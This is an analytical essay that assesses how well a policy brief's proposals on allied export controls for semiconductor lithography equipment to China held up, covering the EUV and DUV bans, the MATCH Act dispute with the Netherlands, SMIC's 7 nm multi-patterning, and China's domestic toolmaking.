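Several of the policy's main elements predate the brief. Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* reported in January 2017 that a presidential science panel had urged the government to defend American dominance in high-end chips against China. The practice of keeping China about two generations behind in chipmaking was even older. The October 2022 controls departed from that practice by trying to push Chinese chipmakers below the level they had already reached.

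The United States put heavy diplomatic pressure on the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, and in 2019 the Dutch government did not renew the export licence. This was the most important control in Khan's plan, but American officials were already pursuing it before he published. Khan and Flynn welcomed the decision in 2020 as a "commendable start".

Much of the legal method for the October 2022 controls came from the measures against Huawei. Washington put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in 2020 it used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign fabs from making chips for it. CSIS considers the 2022 enforcement tools very similar, and notes that the Huawei measures had forced the company's chip-design arm out of the market for several years. In this case policy influenced the brief rather than the reverse, since Khan used the treatment of Huawei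 as his model for presumptive denial. By 2020 Khan was also writing that the government had begun to tighten its controls on China's chip industry, although it still approved most licences.

Khan wanted to let Chinese companies buy AI chips for civilian use while keeping them from the military. CSIS argues that the US government gave up on that distinction because it had failed in practice. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept getting them through shell companies. Because the Biden administration rejected this part of Khan's plan, it is difficult to treat the October 2022 controls as an implementation of the brief.

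The public evidence cannot show whether policy would have been different without Khan's brief. Answering that would require internal documents, or for the officials who wrote the rules to say what they read and what changed their minds. The evidence does support the narrower claim that Khan set out the three-country lithography plan early, that his later version of it shaped the commission's recommendation, and that he then held jobs in which he could press the case himself. The United States would probably have tightened its controls anyway, so Khan's work more likely affected which tools it chose and how it approached the allies.

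### The dispute over immersion DUV

The allied rules still cover only part of what Khan originally targeted. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the bans on advanced DUV machines apply only to particular Chinese companies, so other buyers in China can still order them. ASML sold most of its immersion machines to China in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that SMIC and Huawei are acquiring such tools and adapting them to make advanced chips. The institute wants governments to base controls on what a machine can do, presume that export licenses for all of China will be denied, and restrict the servicing of machines already there.

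A bipartisan bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would do much of this. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill targets immersion DUV systems and support for equipment that China has already received, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls. If they do not, Washington would impose its own restrictions on their companies. A ban on servicing could gradually reduce the output of existing Chinese fabs, as Khan suggested in 2021.

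The bill is closer to the brief's main proposal than any rule so far, but it replaces agreement among the allies with a deadline. The Dutch government rejects that approach. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December 2026, according to the Chinese state media report *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026). A week earlier, his foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also objected.

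The Dutch have a large commercial interest in the outcome. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimated that the controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure in Japan.

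As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. 葉 reports that its supporters were trying to attach it to the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, which Congress expected to vote on before its year-end recess. Senator Pete Ricketts, who is leading the effort, says China must not get the equipment it needs to build its own advanced chip industry. The White House has kept some distance from the bill, telling the EU that it was Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official.

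## Did controls on chipmaking equipment work as the brief expected?

Khan forecast that Chinese chipmaking would fall back to the 90 nm node. Instead, SMIC went from 14 nm in 2019 to selling 7 nm chips in 2022. But it made those chips on imported immersion DUV machines, which the forecast assumed China would lose access to. The allies have withheld only some models of these machines, so the forecast has not really been tested.

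The EUV ban is a clearer test because no EUV machine has entered China. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips, while SMIC's most advanced node in June 2026 was still 7 nm, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC was also working on 5 nm, but too few of the chips on each wafer worked for production to be viable.

### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

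A 7 nm chip has some lines only about 40 nm apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. The best immersion machines cannot print lines closer than about 72 nm apart in one exposure (a 36 nm line and a 36 nm gap). A fab can get around this limit with multi-patterning, which builds up one dense layer from several sparser ones. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Engineers split the dense pattern between two photomasks, with every other line on each.
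2. The fab prints the first set of lines, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary layer on the wafer.
3. The fab coats the wafer with fresh photoresist and prints the second set in the gaps between the first.
4. After another round of etching, the temporary layer holds the full pattern, which the fab transfers to the material underneath.

Without EUV, some layers need three or four exposures. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and AEI reports that a fab without EUV must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. It estimates that Chinese fabs therefore use one and a half to two times as many lithography hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV, which means the same number of machines produces fewer wafers.

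Each extra pass can also add a defect or misalign the lines. If each pass over a critical layer left 99% of chips undamaged, 12 passes would leave 89% working, but 48 would leave only 62%.

AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and that its yield may be as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer, and yields are 20% at SMIC and, for example, 80% at TSMC, each working chip costs SMIC about six times as much as it costs TSMC. A commercial fab could not compete at that cost, but SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have accepted it because they cannot buy EUV machines.

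China has enough immersion machines to make 7 nm chips on a large scale. AEI estimates that Chinese buyers received about 90 of the 129 machines ASML shipped in 2024, and calculates that those 90 alone could support several million 7 nm wafers. This is an upper limit, because many of the machines make older chips or memory. But Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer), and one wafer holds dozens of them, so lithography is unlikely to be the only thing holding Huawei back. AEI also lists memory and chip packaging as bottlenecks.

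A complete ban on immersion DUV would probably have done much more damage. SMEE's most advanced product on the market in 2025 was still a dry lithography machine for the 90 nm node, and AI Futures Project describes its sales as negligible. Khan's reason for choosing 90 nm therefore remained valid for more than five years. The allies would also have had to stop servicing the machines already in China. These need specialised maintenance about every six months, according to AEI, and ASML often provides it on site.

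### China's own lithography machines

Khan's other main forecast was that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, or by the end of 2029. China has since made real progress on immersion DUV, but much less on EUV.

By July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, had started producing immersion DUV machines, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna had taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up linked to Huawei. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

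ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Aishengna's planned output is therefore about 4% of ASML's in 2026 and 15% in 2027. The first machines are for testing on production lines, and many of their critical components still come from Japan. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng design to a machine that ASML introduced in 2008. That design could reportedly reach 7 nm through multi-patterning, as the imported machines can, but its speed and accuracy are not public.

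AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate how long the rest of the work might take. It judged that China's best immersion prototype in 2025 was about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm production, and TSMC took three more to begin making 7 nm chips commercially. At the same pace, China would reach those two milestones in 2033 and 2036. A second method starts from when each industry began developing the technology.

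| Milestone in large-scale commercial use | Matching China's prototype to ASML's machines | Comparing when each industry started |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm | 2033–2036 | 2032–2038 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 2037–2039 | 2038–2044 |

These dates support Khan's forecast, but they are based on the history of a single company, ASML. China could move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked, has generous state funding and can take imported machines apart. Or it could move more slowly because its component suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were. Khan also gave feedback on the forecast that produced these dates, so it is not fully independent of him.

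Analysts at the bank UBS expect faster progress on immersion DUV, with high-volume manufacturing in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The early end of that range falls before Khan's deadline. Even then, Chinese fabs might be using domestic machines because they cannot buy better ones, which would fall short of a competitive industry.

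Chinese EUV machines are much further off. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet printed a wafer. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use about 600 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a fab using one would produce far fewer chips. The company said 90% of the light source's components were Chinese. Staff at the exhibition stand gave the widely repeated estimate of three to five years to mass production, which covered only the light source (Wallstreetcn, *上观：中国极紫外光源样机国产化率达90%，目前距离量产还需3—5年*).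 A full machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages that work with the light source.

Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China was publicising its prototypes partly to persuade the allies that their controls were pointless.

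The Shenzhen project also supports Khan's view that practical know-how was the real bottleneck. People involved said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. China is acquiring some of that know-how by hiring people who have it, and export controls on machines do little to prevent this.

### Faster progress in etching and deposition

China has made faster progress with the tools that Khan called secondary chokepoints. Chinese companies supplied more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that the country's fabs bought in 2025, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. They supplied 25% of the measurement equipment but only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging. Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools, overtook KLA that year to become the world's fifth-largest equipment maker.

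Khan was therefore right to treat lithography as the strongest chokepoint. His fallback, controlling the other tools instead, would probably have become less effective sooner, as he warned in 2021. These market shares are weak evidence about the most advanced chips, though, because Chinese toolmakers sell mainly to fabs making older chips.

### The side effects Khan warned about

#### Lost revenue

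Khan's table of the six leading equipment makers allows a rough estimate of how much revenue they had at stake in China. Multiplying each company's share of the equipment market by China's share of its revenue, then adding the results, gives:

(18.8 × 30% + 17.6 × 15% + 16.8 × 16% + 16.7 × 18% + 6.4 × 16% + 2 × 28%) = 15.6

China accounted for roughly a fifth of the six companies' sales (15.6 divided by their 78.3% market share). The estimate is imprecise because the table uses company-wide revenue, which in Nikon's case includes cameras. But Nikon's market share is so small that leaving it out barely changes the result.

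Sales to China then rose. China accounted for 15% of ASML's revenue in Khan's table, but 41% of its system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS in November 2024, found the same pattern at other companies. For Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA combined, revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate).

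Allen thinks Chinese companies most likely bought equipment early because they expected tighter controls. Industry executives described customers stockpiling tools and struggling to install everything they had bought. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that state-owned companies provided most of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

The surge has since faded. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, and Applied Materials expected to lose $600 million to $710 million in Chinese revenue that fiscal year. But ASML's total sales have grown so much that 20% is still about €9 billion. Its revenue reached a record in the third quarter, and customers were discussing orders for 2030, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

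ITIF argues that American chip companies need foreign sales to pay for research. The same reasoning applies to toolmakers, but so far the controls have not deprived them of that money. A full ban on immersion DUV would have cost ASML much more, so its good results partly reflect how many machines it could still sell.

#### Moving abroad

All six companies in Khan's table are still headquartered in the United States, the Netherlands or Japan. The satellite industry, Khan's example, had good alternatives outside the United States, but a lithography company lacks them because its suppliers and engineers are concentrated in a few places.

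Moving would not free ASML from American controls either. The foreign direct product rule can apply to machines built abroad, and ASML's light sources come from Cymer, its Californian subsidiary.

#### Retaliation

China's retaliation was more serious, and it also relied on supply chokepoints. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many kinds of precision equipment. It also dominates production of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in some specialised chips.

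In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its lithography rules, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024, it banned exports of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington announced new chip controls. China also began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, though mainly in response to American tariffs.

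In October 2025 China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which included case-by-case reviews of exports for making advanced chips. The United States had just extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. The following month, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures. China had used its dominance of rare-earth supply to win relief from an American export control. Tariffs were part of the same dispute, so it is hard to say how much of China's retaliation the equipment controls caused.

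### Did the controls push China towards self-sufficiency?

The main objection to the controls is that they encouraged China to replace the foreign machines it depended on. William Reinsch and colleagues made this case at CSIS in November 2024, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. ASML's chief financial officer made a similar argument against the MATCH Act, saying the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The argument could still be right even though ASML has an obvious commercial interest in making it.

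Allen answers that China was already trying to replace foreign equipment. In a 2015 roadmap, the government called for Chinese-made immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The state had been funding toolmakers for years, and their research spending was growing rapidly both before and after the controls. CSIS also points to solar cells, where China came to dominate the manufacturing equipment without American export controls to spur it.

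Allen accepts that American controls made China's effort more urgent. After Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Chinese leaders put more weight on self-reliance. The memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, a project that involved more than 800 people, though it faced no significant American controls at the time. But Allen argues that wanting to replace foreign tools is different from being able to, and that the later controls also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts and expertise.

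Developments since his paper give the critics more support. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment purchases by Chinese fabs rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025. The Chinese government now requires chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic suppliers. The controls are unlikely to be the only cause, but they gave fabs a good reason to try Chinese tools they had avoided.

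That matters especially for lithography, because toolmakers improve their machines by working with the fabs that use them. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese fabs prefer ASML's machines when they can get them. A full ban would remove that choice and give Aishengna more committed customers, but it would also deprive China of machines it could use immediately or take apart to study. Chinese lithography is still years behind, so a ban now would probably hurt China more than it helped, but the balance will shift as the domestic machines improve.

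#### The Cold War comparison

A September 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review looked for lessons in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Selling a restricted item required every member's approval, so the United States could veto an ally's sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, gives members no veto, so the three governments in Khan's plan rely on separate national rules.

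Even a veto did not stop every sale. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Companies have a much stronger commercial reason to sell to China today. The Soviet bloc was a minor customer for most Western technology companies, whereas China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country.
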